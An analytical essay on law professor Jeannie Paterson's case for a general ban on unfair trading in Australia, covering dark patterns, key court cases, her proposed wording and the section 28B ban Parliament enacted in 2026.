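# Jeannie Paterson on dark patterns, AI-driven manipulation and Australia's ban on unfair trading

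## What gap in Australian consumer law does Paterson want to close?

In consumer law, unfair trading is business conduct that harms consumers by interfering with their choices, whether or not the business tells them anything false. The European Union and the United States have general bans on it, but Australia had no such ban for half a century. Its national statute, the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), and the Act that preceded it banned misleading selling, the worst kinds of exploitation, and specific practices such as pyramid schemes. Parliament added a general ban in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

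Jeannie Marie Paterson is a professor of consumer protection and technology law at the University of Melbourne and has written in favour of a ban on unfair trading since 2014. According to her Broad Institute speaker biography, she is also the founding director of the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics. Her case for the ban draws on her work on support for consumers in hardship and the regulation of AI in consumer markets, both listed as research themes on Melbourne Law School's page *Jeannie Paterson*.

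### The existing rules

Section 18 of the ACL bans conduct that misleads or deceives people, or is likely to. The rule dates from 1974, and a business can break it without meaning to, because the court asks whether the conduct would be likely to mislead an ordinary or reasonable member of the audience. The Treasury pointed out in its 2023 consultation paper on the reform, *Protecting consumers from unfair trading practices*, that silence may mislead when customers could reasonably expect the business to disclose a fact, but that the section rarely requires a business to volunteer information.

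The rules on unconscionable conduct deal with exploitation. Section 20 carries over a doctrine from equity, the branch of judge-made law that softened strict legal rules. Under that doctrine, a stronger party may not take advantage of another's "special disadvantage", such as illness, illiteracy or a language barrier. Section 21 is not limited by that doctrine. It bans conduct that is unconscionable "in all the circumstances", and it can apply to a whole system of selling without any identified victim. Parliament never defined "unconscionable", but section 22 lists factors for the judge to weigh, including pressure, unfair tactics, good faith and the price the customer could have got elsewhere. The New South Wales Court of Appeal once required "a high level of moral obloquy", roughly disgraceful wrongdoing. Courts have since moved towards a standard of conscience that draws on community values,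 though conduct must still be much worse than unfair to breach it.

A third set of rules covers unfair terms in standard form contracts. A court can strike out a term if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, would cause detriment, and is not reasonably necessary to protect the supplier's legitimate interests. These rules apply only to the contract's terms, so they do not cover how a business persuaded someone to sign or how it behaves while the contract runs, even if it uses a fair term unfairly.

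A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the business's benefit. Suppose a streaming service lets people join on one screen but makes them click through six to leave. The link to cancel sits in a menu few people open. On each screen the customer has to confirm the decision again, with a large coloured button for staying and small grey text for leaving. Every word on those screens is true, so section 18 is of little use. The contract terms may be fair, and a few minutes of irritation falls far short of conduct that offends conscience. A customer who gives up on the fourth screen pays for another month and probably has no claim under any of the three general rules.

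Other dark patterns are already unlawful. For example, a banner saying that two rooms are left when there are forty is a false statement. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national regulator, accepts that the ACL covers some dark patterns but thinks that many fall outside it. Dark patterns are common. The Treasury cites a survey by the Consumer Policy Research Centre in which 83 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one negative consequence of a site or app whose design aimed to influence them. But the centre was campaigning for the ban, and the figure doesn't show how many of these designs are lawful.

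### The first argument: a clearer rule

Paterson was working on this gap before she turned to digital practices. In *“Safety Net” Consumer Protection*, Paterson and Brody (2014) described "predatory business models", which make money from customers who are poorly placed to protect themselves. Her co-author, Gerard Brody, was from the Consumer Action Law Centre, a Melbourne advocacy group. One of their examples is a lease that charged a customer $26,200 over 42 months for a car worth $8,000. Another is a funeral policy that, for someone who took it out at 50, would have cost more than $15,700 in premiums by the age of 81, for a payout of $6,000.

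They argued that such a business does wrong when it shares moral responsibility for a customer's reduced ability to look after their own interests, for instance by aiming its advertising at people in trouble or by burying an odd contract structure in a rushed sales pitch. Unequal bargaining power is not enough, because nearly every consumer transaction has it. A customer's age or poverty is not enough either, since old or poor people are often entirely capable and other people are sometimes not. On their account, vulnerability depends on the circumstances of the deal.

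Such businesses can avoid detailed rules by changing how they operate so that the wording no longer covers them. The ACL imposes cooling-off periods and disclosure duties on unsolicited door-to-door sales, but not on sales visits that the householder has agreed to. Sellers of educational software costing between $4,000 and $8,000 visited by invitation, so these rules did not apply to them. The "safety net" in the title is a broad standard meant to catch conduct that the specific rules miss.

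Section 21 was already a provision of that kind, and in 2014 Paterson and Brody thought the courts were using it well. The Full Federal Court had found against Lux, which offered elderly people a free vacuum cleaner check as a pretext for selling them a new machine. In another case, a judge had found it unconscionable to sell payday borrowers credit insurance that was very unlikely ever to benefit them.

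Their case for replacing or supplementing a rule that works came from a comparison with the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the European Union's 2005 law. Under its general clause, a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. First, it must fall short of "professional diligence", the skill and care that honest market practice or good faith would lead one to expect. Second, it must materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or be likely to. This means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken. If a trader targets a particular group, the test uses the average member of that group. The directive supplements this clause with separate bans on misleading and aggressive practices and a blacklist of practices that are always unfair.

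Paterson and Brody thought it unclear whether this scheme would catch more than section 21 did. They saw its advantage as clearer guidance, because a shopkeeper has some idea of what "unfair" means but is less likely to understand the legal term "unconscionable", and the directive's definitions and blacklist help further. That is a decent argument for clearer law, but it would not have satisfied the officials who reviewed the ACL a few years later, who wanted evidence of conduct that the existing law did not catch.

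### *ASIC v Kobelt*

Consumer Affairs Australia and New Zealand, a forum of government consumer agencies, conducted the review and reported in 2017. It left section 21 alone, in part because the courts seemed to be freeing the section from the older, narrower equitable doctrine. In *Beyond Unconscionability*, which acknowledges Paterson's comments, Felstead (2022) argues that the High Court's June 2019 decision in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Kobelt* removed this reason for waiting.

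Lindsay Kobelt ran a general store in Mintabie, in remote South Australia. Almost all his customers were Anangu, Aboriginal people from two distant communities, most of them poor and with little formal education. He sold them groceries, fuel and second-hand cars on "book-up", a form of credit for which customers handed over a debit card and its PIN. When their wages or welfare payments arrived, Kobelt withdrew all or nearly all of the money before they had a practical chance to spend it elsewhere. At least half went towards the debt, and he held the rest for the customer's later purchases, according to the High Court of Australia's summary, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Lindsay Kobelt* (2019). His records were "inadequate and often illegible", according to the catchwords to the High Court's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Kobelt* (2019).

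ASIC, the financial services regulator, sued under the financial services equivalent of section 21. The trial judge found the system unconscionable because it took advantage of the customers' vulnerability to tie them to the store. The Full Federal Court disagreed, and the High Court upheld the Full Court by four to three. The majority found that book-up made the customers more vulnerable to exploitation, but that Kobelt had not exploited them. The customers understood the basic arrangement and accepted it voluntarily. For many, it was the only way to buy a car or get credit. It helped them to buy food between pay days, and it could protect their money from "humbugging", a cultural practice that obliged them to share with certain relatives. A separate finding that Kobelt had given credit without a licence still stands, as ASIC (2019) stressed in its statement on the day of the High Court's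 decision.

Of the eleven judges who heard the case across its three stages, four thought the system unconscionable and seven did not, which suggests the outcome was hard to predict. Justice Edelman, one of the dissenters, had written that the bar might be lowered only if Parliament replaced "unconscionable" with "unjust" or "unfair". Justice Chris Maxwell of the Victorian Court of Appeal soon gave the idea some support in a speech, and Rod Sims, then chairman of the ACCC, said Parliament should change the test if it meant unfairness. To reformers, the case seemed to prove that a storekeeper could hold the cards and PINs of some of the poorest people in the country, empty their accounts on pay day, and stay within the law on unconscionable conduct.

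*Kobelt* shows how high the bar for unconscionability is, but it is poor evidence that a ban on unfair trading would have covered Kobelt's conduct. Gilbert + Tobin (2019), a commercial law firm, doubted that an unfairness test would have changed the result, because no judge who found for Kobelt showed any discomfort with it. That doubt seems right, at least for a rule on the European model. The UCPD's general clause depends on whether a practice impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision, and the majority held that Kobelt's customers knew what they were choosing.

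### The second argument: a borrowed rule

A year later Paterson returned to the question with Elise Bant in an article in the *Journal of Consumer Policy*, published online in 2020 and in print in 2021. They wrote about predatory business "systems", which by design or in operation target vulnerable consumers with costly, unsuitable products. Their concern now extended to online marketing that used data to identify a consumer's weaknesses precisely. Paterson and Bant treated the proposed ban as a legal "transplant" from Europe or America, and supported Australia adopting it while recognising its limits.

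The US and European laws that Australia could borrow from use different tests. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. A practice may be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This is close to a cost-benefit calculation, and it deliberately leaves out community morality. The European clause starts with the consumer's decision. A European regulator would ask whether the streaming service's six screens kept people in subscriptions they would have dropped, and whether a trader acting in good faith would have built them. An American regulator would ask how much money customers lost and whether they could reasonably have got out anyway. In her own proposed wording in 2024, Paterson adopted the European idea of material distortion.

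The United States and Australia also differ in enforcement. A first breach of section 5 does not lead directly to a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission usually negotiates undertakings with the company, which faces penalties if it breaks them. Facebook's $5 billion settlement in 2019 arose from alleged breaches of an order it had agreed to in 2012. Australian regulators more often go straight to court and ask for high penalties, and Gilbert + Tobin argued that a vague standard is poorly suited to that approach. This argument concerns how a ban should be enforced and leaves open whether Australia needs one.

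### The dispute over whether a gap exists

Some lawyers thought there was no gap. In *Unfair trading practices* (2024), a submission to the Treasury, the Law Council of Australia's Competition and Consumer Committee argued that the ACL already dealt effectively with the practices on the Treasury's list. The ACCC kept winning cases under the existing law. It had beaten Coles over bread advertised as "Baked Today, Sold Today", and Mazda and Fitbit over what they told customers about their rights when products failed, with penalties of $11.5 million and $11 million respectively. The committee added that foreign bans look broad partly because they include misleading conduct, which Australia prohibits separately. It suggested that if the problem was that several practices broke the law only in combination, guidance might solve it.

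The legal profession was split. Terceiro (2024), deputy chair of the Council's committee on small and medium enterprises, wrote that the majority view across that committee, the Council's Australian Consumer Law Committee and two state law societies favoured a general ban. Outside the profession, the Internet Association of Australia was also unconvinced that existing law fell short, and preferred to leave problems with personal data to privacy law (IAA, 2024). The Australian Industry Group, an employers' body, later supported the aim of tackling dark patterns but opposed the government's drafting.

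In each of the committee's victories, the business had told customers something misleading. Nobody disputes that section 18 works in such cases. The cases that regulators lost are a better test of the law. The Treasury set out four of them, some more useful than others.

*Medibank* is the strongest example because the judge found unfairness but no breach. The ACCC alleged that the health insurer had promised members written notice of detrimental changes, then stopped covering certain out-of-pocket costs for hospital scans and pathology without telling them. The ACCC lost at trial and again on appeal in 2018. Justice Beach accepted that Medibank had acted harshly and unfairly, but said "this is not enough to establish statutory unconscionability". The conduct also fits the European idea of distortion, because members who did not know of the change had no reason to look for another insurer.

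In *AGL South Australia*, the regulator won on one price rise and lost on the next. In 2012 the electricity company told customers they would keep their discount, although its new rates had eroded it, and the court ordered it to pay $700,000 in penalties. When AGL raised rates again in 2013, the regulator complained that it had left out information. The court held that customers had no reasonable expectation of being told this information, so omitting it was not misleading. The committee responds to such cases by saying that the law already requires disclosure wherever people can reasonably expect it, but AGL won under that same rule. This leaves a modest gap, and its size depends on how much explanation one thinks a power company owes its customers.

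Both sides of the reform debate cite *Mazda* in support. The ACCC alleged that the carmaker had refused refunds to owners of repeatedly failing cars and pressed them to accept lesser offers. The Federal Court called this "appalling customer service" but held that it was not unconscionable. The ACCC did win on the false statements Mazda's staff had made about customers' rights, and Mazda had to pay $11.5 million for those. The real argument for reform is that the law would not have reached a company that wore its customers down with delay but never misstated their rights. *Mazda* is only indirect evidence of that gap, because the law did reach the carmaker.

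*Pitt* is the weakest example. Zane Pitt, an estate agent, bought the house of a pensioner in financial difficulty for $175,000 and sold it to his daughter, who demolished it and built two dwellings that sold for $765,000 in total. The gap between the figures is less damning than it looks because the second includes two new houses. The South Australian Court of Appeal accepted that the pensioner was vulnerable but not that Pitt had acted against conscience. Like *Kobelt*, the case shows that the legal standard is hard to meet. The facts the Treasury gives don't make clear whether Pitt distorted the man's decision or simply got a good price from someone with few options.

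None of the four cases concerns a website or an app, so the evidence of a gap for dark patterns comes from the wording of the ACL. A design that obstructs people without misleading them falls outside section 18, and one that only wastes their time and a month's subscription fee is unlikely to be unconscionable. This reasoning is sound, and guidance would not close the gap. ACCC guidance on how section 18 applies to a scarcity banner combined with late fees might help with the combinations the committee had in mind, but it cannot make section 18 cover a cancellation process in which every statement is true. By May 2026 the committee was objecting mainly to the drafting of the reform, and in the Law Council of Australia's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) it acknowledged the government's aim of strengthening the ACL.

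## How would Paterson word the ban, and what would it catch?

In October 2024 the Australian government said it would consult on how to design a ban, and the debate shifted from whether the ACL had a gap to how to word the rule. The Treasury published a draft test in a second consultation paper the next month. Paterson responded on 16 December with Swetha Meenal Ananthapadmanaban and Eleanor Twomey, on behalf of the University of Melbourne's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics.

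Under the Treasury's draft, a business would break the law if its conduct unreasonably distorted or manipulated a consumer's economic decision-making or behaviour and also caused that consumer material detriment. In *Submission to UTP*, Paterson, Ananthapadmanaban and Twomey (2024) drop the detriment requirement. They would ban conduct that materially distorts the economic decisions or behaviour of the consumers it is aimed at. Under either version, a likely effect is enough. The table compares both with the general clause of the UCPD, the European directive.

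| | Treasury draft, November 2024 | Paterson and colleagues, December 2024 | UCPD general clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on decisions | "unreasonably distorts or manipulates" | "materially distorts" | "materially distorts" |
| Whose decisions | "a consumer" | the consumers to whom the conduct was directed | the average consumer, or the average member of a targeted group |
| Standard of business behaviour | none beyond "unreasonably" | none | professional diligence |
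| Separate harm | "material detriment", financial or otherwise | none | none |

Paterson and her co-authors kept the European condition about distorted behaviour but left out the one about professional diligence, so their rule is wider than the European one. Under the European general clause, a trader who has met the standard of professional diligence is not in breach, however much the practice changes what people buy.

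### Dropping detriment

Paterson and colleagues called the detriment requirement "redundant and distracting". In their view, the distorted choice is itself the harm, and a regulator should not have to prove further loss. They also argued that small effects add up. A person may meet a buried cancel button on one company's site and a pre-ticked box on another's, and perhaps neither causes enough loss on its own to justify a case.

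The Treasury wanted the requirement as a threshold, so that regulators would know when to step in and businesses what was in scope. But it interpreted "detriment" broadly, to include inconvenience, emotional harm and loss of autonomy. On that reading, almost anyone whose choice a business has distorted has suffered some detriment, so the main dispute is over the word "material".

The one-limb test also has a materiality threshold, which weakens the argument about small effects. Neither that test nor the Treasury's would catch a design that barely affects what people choose. Removing the detriment requirement makes a difference when a design clearly changes people's choices but the loss is small or hard to prove. This is common with cheap subscriptions, so the change is still worth making.

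### Dropping "manipulates" and "unreasonably"

Paterson and colleagues based their case against these two words partly on dictionary definitions. The Macquarie Dictionary defines "manipulate" as managing or influencing "by artful skill, or deviousness", which they thought too broad because it would cover an advertisement that is merely clever. "Distort", by contrast, means to pervert or misrepresent, so they thought a "reasonable" distortion was a contradiction in terms and "unreasonably" added nothing.

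The EU's Digital Services Act uses both "manipulate" and "distort". It bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or "otherwise" materially distort their ability to decide freely. The "otherwise" suggests that its drafters saw manipulation as one way of distorting a choice. If so, an Australian ban loses little by leaving out "manipulate".

The Treasury's draft applied "material" to the detriment, using it to mean relevant and not insignificant. Paterson and her co-authors applied the word, with the same meaning, to the distortion. "Not insignificant" would give regulators a threshold, and "relevant" would require a link between the conduct and its effect. They added that sharing wording with Europe and Britain would encourage Australian judges to consult their decisions.

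But the European definition requires an appreciable effect on people's ability to make an informed decision, and the one-line draft doesn't. An Australian court might read that requirement into the ban, or it might accept any effect on choice that was more than trivial.

### Whose choice counts

The Treasury wrote "a consumer" to keep small businesses outside the first version of the ban. Paterson and colleagues noticed that the phrase left open whether the ban would apply if a business distorted the choice of anyone at all, including someone it had never addressed. They expected courts to read the phrase narrowly but suggested stating explicitly that the test concerns the people the business aimed its conduct at.

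Paterson and her co-authors rejected the European "average consumer" standard, which the European Court of Justice describes as a consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". They argued that it ignores how differently people handle information, and critics also say it fails vulnerable people. They rejected Europe's separate category of vulnerable consumers too. Article 5(3) of the directive protects identifiable groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Following work by the OECD, they argued that vulnerability can also come from grief, poor mental health or the design itself.

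This extends Paterson's 2014 argument that vulnerability depends on the circumstances of the deal. Her earlier article with Brody was more favourable to the European category, though. May Fong Cheong, a law academic at UNSW Sydney, drew on that article in a 2023 submission to say that the category risks making vulnerability all or nothing but can help with products that inexperienced buyers misunderstand.

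Paterson and her co-authors expected judges to borrow from the law on misleading conduct instead of using the European categories. The court would consider the range of reasonable responses when a business addresses the public, and the person's characteristics when it addresses one person. This should protect more people than the European standard, because Australian courts already picture an audience that includes "the astute and the gullible". But a reaction that the judge thinks unreasonable would still not count.

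### Two standards they refused

The Treasury suggested the "legitimate interest" test from the rules on unfair contract terms as an alternative to "unreasonably". Under that test, the business would have to prove that its conduct was reasonably necessary. The ACCC thought a well-framed version could protect objectively reasonable conduct and make it more certain how the ban applies.

Paterson and colleagues objected that courts had interpreted legitimate interests broadly in cases about contract terms. They also feared that a practice would pass as legitimate because a whole industry used it. That fear is well founded for dark patterns, because a business could often show that its design was normal. An international sweep in 2024 found at least one dark pattern in 75.7 per cent of the websites and apps it examined.

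Consumer groups agreed with much of this. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *make unfair illegal* also opposed a legitimate interest test, the "average consumer" standard and a requirement that harm be "substantial". But the centre disagreed with Paterson about the word "unreasonable". The Treasury cited the centre's joint submission, which supported the word as an objective standard that can take account of the product, the customer and the context.

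The other standard was professional diligence. Cheong wanted Australia to adopt both European conditions. She thought a standard of skill and care tied to the trader's own field would limit liability fairly, and that "honest market practice" fitted the community values Australian judges already apply to unconscionable conduct. The Treasury had left professional diligence out because its draft banned only unreasonable conduct, which made a second test unnecessary. Paterson and her co-authors removed "unreasonably" as well, arguing that materially distorting someone's choices already involves a failure of good faith or care.

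### The grey list

With so short a test, much of the guidance would have to come from examples. A grey list is a non-exhaustive list in the law of practices that may be unfair, depending on the circumstances. A practice on the list is not automatically illegal, unlike one on the UCPD's blacklist, and a practice missing from it may still be. The Treasury's draft had four entries:

- leaving out material information
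- giving material information unclearly, too late or in overwhelming quantity
- impeding consumers' use of their contractual or other legal rights
- using online design to "unduly pressure, obstruct or undermine" an economic decision.

Paterson and colleagues asked for three additions. "False hierarchy" means giving visual prominence to the option that suits the business. "Confirm-shaming" means wording a choice so that it looks like a poor decision. "Pre-selection" means setting a default that benefits the trader or treating silence as consent. They gave the example of Epic Games, a video game company whose customers had to tick a box to stop it storing their card details. They wanted pre-selection to have a slightly lower threshold than "interface interference", an existing OECD category of dark pattern. They thought interface interference better described Adobe's conduct. According to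 a US government complaint, Adobe pre-selected an annual plan and put the full details of its early termination fee in the fine print.

They wanted the entries to remain examples, because businesses can design around a fixed checklist and a listed practice is sometimes harmless. For example, an extra step before cancellation may keep a customer from losing unsaved digital content. They then applied the draft list and their own wording to two real services.

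### Audible's cancellation path

Customers who tried to cancel Audible, Amazon's audiobook subscription service, first saw a screen on which "switch membership" stood out more than "cancel membership". Paterson and colleagues classed this as a false hierarchy and doubted that the draft list clearly covered it. No court or regulator had examined Audible's cancellation process when they wrote. As evidence that the design changed behaviour, they cited a survey in which one in four Australians perceived such tactics as manipulative. This is poor evidence, because people can notice a tactic without being influenced by it.

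The next screen put "pause membership" first and the option to continue cancelling at the very bottom, so the customer had to scroll past messages and pictures about the benefits they would lose. Paterson and her co-authors called this confirm-shaming, and said it exploits loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Again, they thought the draft list was unclear about this kind of design. The label barely fits, because the Treasury uses it for designs that unfairly make people feel bad about a choice, and a reminder that members lose their benefits is a mild example at most.

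Audible then offered a discounted premium plan, a cheaper standard plan that it had not shown at sign-up, and another chance to pause. "Finish cancelling" was again at the bottom. Paterson and her co-authors accepted that a cheaper plan might help someone leaving because of the price. They objected to the layout because it made the offers more prominent than the option to cancel, and said that including "false hierarchy" on the list would settle the point.

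For this step they also relied on the US Negative Option Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had amended in October 2024 to make subscriptions easier to cancel. They read the amended rule as allowing retention offers only if these put up no further barriers to cancelling. A federal appeals court vacated the amendment on 8 July 2025, shortly before businesses had to comply with all of it, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of its effects. The FTC began again in March 2026, asking for public comment in its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026).

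For now the US rule covers only plans such as product-of-the-month clubs, and FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it applied to 25 sellers. The court's objection was procedural, so it does not count against easy cancellation. A separate 2010 statute still requires online sellers to offer "simple mechanisms" to stop recurring charges. Audible's cancellation path might breach that statute, but the 2024 amendment no longer supports the comparison.

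After the offers, the customer saw a feedback survey, which Paterson and her co-authors thought justified. The customer then saw a screen with a one-click button for resubscribing, and received an email with another. They had little objection to either button on its own, but they objected to the contrast between one click to return and several screens to leave, which could lead people to reverse a decision they had just made.

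They concluded that the whole path materially distorts behaviour even if no single step does. They also accepted that the draft list's entry on online design already covered the whole path, so their additions would mostly give certainty about individual steps. They had no figures on how many people set out to cancel Audible and stayed, which is the evidence a regulator would want for this claim.

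### Epic Games and the undo button

Epic Games publishes *Fortnite*, a video game that is free to download and sells extras inside the game. Paterson and colleagues drew on the FTC's complaint against Epic and looked first at the download page. It had a bright yellow "GET" button next to the word "Free", and a notice about in-game purchases at the foot of the page. Epic later moved the notice to the top, in small grey type. Neither version explained how the company would seek authorisation for purchases, and children could buy things with one click. Paterson and colleagues thought the draft list covered the missing information, and arguably the design too.

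The second practice concerned payment cards. When people bought something in its store, Epic saved their card details and used them for later purchases in *Fortnite*. After complaints about unauthorised charges, it added a box that customers could tick to make a one-time payment without saving the card. The box was in smaller type, and Epic kept the card details unless the customer ticked it. Paterson and her co-authors were unsure whether the draft list covered this. The small type might count as unclear information, or the box might count as design that undermined a decision, but neither entry deals directly with defaults, as "pre-selection" would.

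The third practice was inside the game, where players could buy an item by pressing one button, with no confirmation pop-up, and sometimes did so by accident while previewing it. To reverse the purchase, they had to hold down a button and then confirm the request. Epic later shrank this undo option and moved it to the bottom of the screen. The undo rate then fell by 35 per cent, according to the FTC complaint as cited in the submission. This before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, but it measures what players did, which none of the Audible evidence does. Paterson and her co-authors thought the draft list covered this practice adequately.

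Epic settled with the FTC, although their account says its practices were held to violate US law. The FTC finalised an order requiring the company to pay $245 million to consumers. It had alleged hundreds of millions of dollars in unauthorised charges, so the case would probably satisfy the Treasury's detriment limb as easily as the one-limb test. Audible better shows where the two drafts might differ, because a customer who gives up may lose only a month's fee and some time.

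### Is "distort" enough?

Businesses advertise to change what people buy. To call a change a distortion, a judge needs some idea of what the customer would have chosen under fair conditions, and the word "distortion" doesn't specify that. For example, a supermarket that puts chocolate beside the till sells more chocolate, but a judge would have to decide whether it had distorted its customers' choices or just tempted them. Paterson and colleagues wrote that businesses could be certain the ban would not catch accepted marketing techniques that are fair to consumers, but that doesn't help when a technique's fairness is disputed.

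In their own examples, they return to the kind of standard they had removed. They accepted Audible's feedback survey because it served the customer's interests as well as the trader's. They allowed friction that prevents the loss of unsaved content, and they aimed their entry on false hierarchy at options that "disproportionately benefit businesses". In each case, they weighed the reason for a design against its effect on customers. A court applying "unreasonably", or a legitimate interest test, would do the same openly.

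Kayleen Manwaring, who contributed to the same UNSW submission as Cheong, supported a general ban but warned that very broad prohibitions on commercial influence would be unrealistic. She asked whether society agrees that advertisers should leave some cognitive biases alone while others are "fair game", a question the one-line test leaves to the courts.

Writing the European definition into the test would help, because chocolate by the till does not obviously stop anyone from making an informed decision. The definition fits Audible less well, since a customer struggling through the screens may know exactly what they want to do. The European guidance that Paterson and her co-authors cited on Audible comes from a different part of the directive, Article 9(d), which covers disproportionate barriers to ending a contract, and their wording has no equivalent of that article. The Treasury was also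 considering a rule that leaving a subscription must be as easy as joining, which would cover Audible without any argument about distortion.

Removing the harm requirement makes the missing definition matter more. Suppose an electricity company pre-selects the cheapest plan for each customer and says so clearly. Many customers will keep the default, so the design affects their choices, but they save money. The company would almost certainly not breach the Treasury's draft. Under the one-line test, the outcome would depend on whether a judge regards a helpful default as a distortion. The grey list would include pre-selection only where it benefits the trader, but that entry would not limit the test itself.

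A regulator is unlikely to sue over cheap electricity, but companies still have to plan around the text of the law, and comparable breaches of the ACL carry maximum penalties of $50 million or more. American law avoids the problem by requiring substantial injury. Paterson's test is too wide unless the European definition is added. It could then do without a separate harm requirement, because every breach would involve a business impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and those people then making a decision they would not otherwise have made.

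## What did Parliament enact, and how far does it match her proposal?

The government announced in November 2025 that it would go ahead with a ban. On 9 February 2026 it published an exposure draft of the bill and allowed two weeks for comment. The bill it introduced on 1 April differed from that draft in several places. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 14 May, and the Senate sent it to a committee the same day for a short inquiry. Parliament passed it on 2 July without amendment, according to Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026), a law firm's briefing, so the Act has the same text as the bill. The Act takes effect on 1 July 2027, and the minister must arrange a review within two years of that date.

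The general ban is in section 28B of the ACL, and Parliament enacted two narrower sets of rules with it. Businesses that display a base price will have to show any transaction fee next to it. Those that sell subscriptions will have to disclose the main terms and offer a way to cancel that is easy to find, straightforward and limited to reasonably necessary steps.

The subscription rule deals with Audible's cancellation path more directly than a general ban could, because the regulator does not have to prove that the screens distorted anyone's decision. The rule allows steps that protect the subscriber's interests, which should cover the warning about unsaved content that Paterson and her co-authors defended. It may be stricter than they were about feedback surveys. Thompson, Hick and colleagues write in *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime*, a briefing from the law firm Allens,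 that requiring extensive feedback is unlikely to count as reasonable.

### The elements of section 28B

Under subsection (1), a person "must not, in trade or commerce, engage in unfair trading practices". Subsection (2), which Dundas Lawyers' *Overview of the Unfair Trading Practices Bill 2026* reproduces, defines such a practice. The conduct must be connected with supplying goods or services to a consumer, or offering to. It must manipulate the consumer or unreasonably distort the environment in which the consumer makes a decision, or be likely to do either. It must also cause the consumer detriment, or be likely to.

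The government intended "in connection with" supply to include conduct that affects how customers use something they have already bought, according to the bill's Explanatory Memorandum, as cited in DLA Piper's *Australia introduces new unfair trading practices laws, expanded drip pricing protections* (2026).

The Act doesn't define "manipulate". According to the memorandum, manipulation is "wrongful interference" that changes a consumer's behaviour or decisions in a way that is against their interests. It may exploit a common cognitive bias, for example by creating false urgency, and the business need not have been dishonest. Legitimate, reasonable or generally accepted marketing is not meant to count. Lane, Rajagopalan and Lee (2026) point out in *Australian Consumer Law update* that these explanations are not definitions in the Act. A court can consult them but is not bound by them.

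In the Act, distortion refers to the environment in which the consumer makes a decision. The memorandum describes two kinds. A business may encourage people to enter a transaction they would otherwise have been unlikely to make, or it may obstruct them from carrying out a decision they have already made, such as seeking a refund. One way of doing this is to bury the key facts in excessive and confusing information.

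Detriment includes wasted time, frustration and reduced choice as well as financial loss, according to the Parliamentary Library's Bills Digest, a briefing for members of parliament that draws on the memorandum. The ban does not apply if the consumer is a company or is buying in the course of carrying on a business. Anyone who relies on that exclusion must point to evidence that it applies.

Subsection (6) contains the grey list. Three of its four examples, which concern legal rights and missing or unclear information, closely follow the Treasury's 2024 draft. The fourth, which the draft limited to online design, now covers any environment that puts consumers under unreasonable pressure or obstructs them in making or carrying out a decision.

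A listed practice is unlawful only if it also meets the conditions in subsection (2). The example about missing information could still help the regulator in a case like the one it lost over AGL's 2013 price rise. Under section 28B, the regulator could argue that the missing information was material, that the omission distorted the environment in which customers decided whether to stay, and that customers paid more as a result.

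### How the Act compares with Paterson's wording

The table compares the Act with the test that Paterson and colleagues proposed in December 2024. It is based only on those two texts, and neither shows that her submission influenced the drafting.

| | Paterson and colleagues, December 2024 | Section 28B |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | left out | enough on its own, with no qualifying word |
| Reasonableness | left out; the distortion must be "material" | "unreasonably" applies to distortion only |
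| Detriment | not required | required, but need not be financial or "material" |
| Whose decision counts | the consumers to whom the conduct was directed | the consumer who receives the supply or offer |
| Examples | the Treasury's four, plus false hierarchy, confirm-shaming and pre-selection | four, none of which names her three additions |

The Act matches her proposal most closely in what it leaves out. It has no "average consumer", no special category of vulnerable consumers, no standard of professional diligence and no exception for a business's legitimate interests. The Treasury's main draft of November 2024 had none of these either, so Parliament may simply have kept to the Treasury's approach. The Act also requires a link between the consumer and a supply or an offer, which largely resolves her concern about people the business had never addressed.

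Parliament did the opposite of what she recommended on manipulation. She had thought the word would catch advertising that was merely clever. The exposure draft at least required the manipulation to be unreasonable, but the bill dropped that requirement. The memorandum excludes generally accepted marketing, which addresses clever advertising but revives her worry about practices that pass as legitimate because a whole industry uses them. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the practice is acceptable to consumers as well as to the industry.

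Keeping "unreasonably" for distortion is a smaller departure than it looks, because Paterson and her co-authors applied a similar standard in their own examples.

The detriment requirement falls between her proposal and the Treasury's. Parliament kept the requirement, which she had called redundant, but removed the word "material", which had made it hard to meet for cheap subscriptions. If reduced choice counts as detriment, most conduct that distorts a choice will meet the requirement almost automatically. The requirement still protects the electricity company whose default saves customers money, a case Paterson's test left uncertain, so the Act is better than her proposal on this point.

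The Act may be wider than her test in one respect. If a customer of the streaming service clicks through all six screens and cancels after ten minutes, the design hasn't changed that customer's decision. Under Paterson's wording, a regulator would probably have to argue that the design was likely to change other people's decisions. Under section 28B, the regulator could argue that the screens distorted the environment and that the lost ten minutes were a detriment, even if nobody gave up on cancelling.

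The grey list gives less certainty than she wanted. The Treasury's 2024 draft covered online design that would "undermine" a decision, a word Paterson and her co-authors thought might cover Epic's tick box, but the Act's list drops it. The Bills Digest describes defaults as one of the bill's targets, but the list doesn't mention them. A regulator could still challenge a harmful default under the general test. Thompson and colleagues say confirm-shaming may count as a dark pattern under the new law.

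### Objections from business

The Australian Industry Group, an employers' body, told the Treasury that the exposure draft was too uncertain. It said that counting non-financial harm such as wasted time made the meaning of "manipulation" unclear, and that courts might later condemn common techniques such as urgency messages or optimising a user interface. It wanted the ban to cover only material financial detriment. The Australian Finance Industry Association suggested that the ban should apply only where the detriment was economically meaningful, foreseeable and more than a trivial inconvenience.

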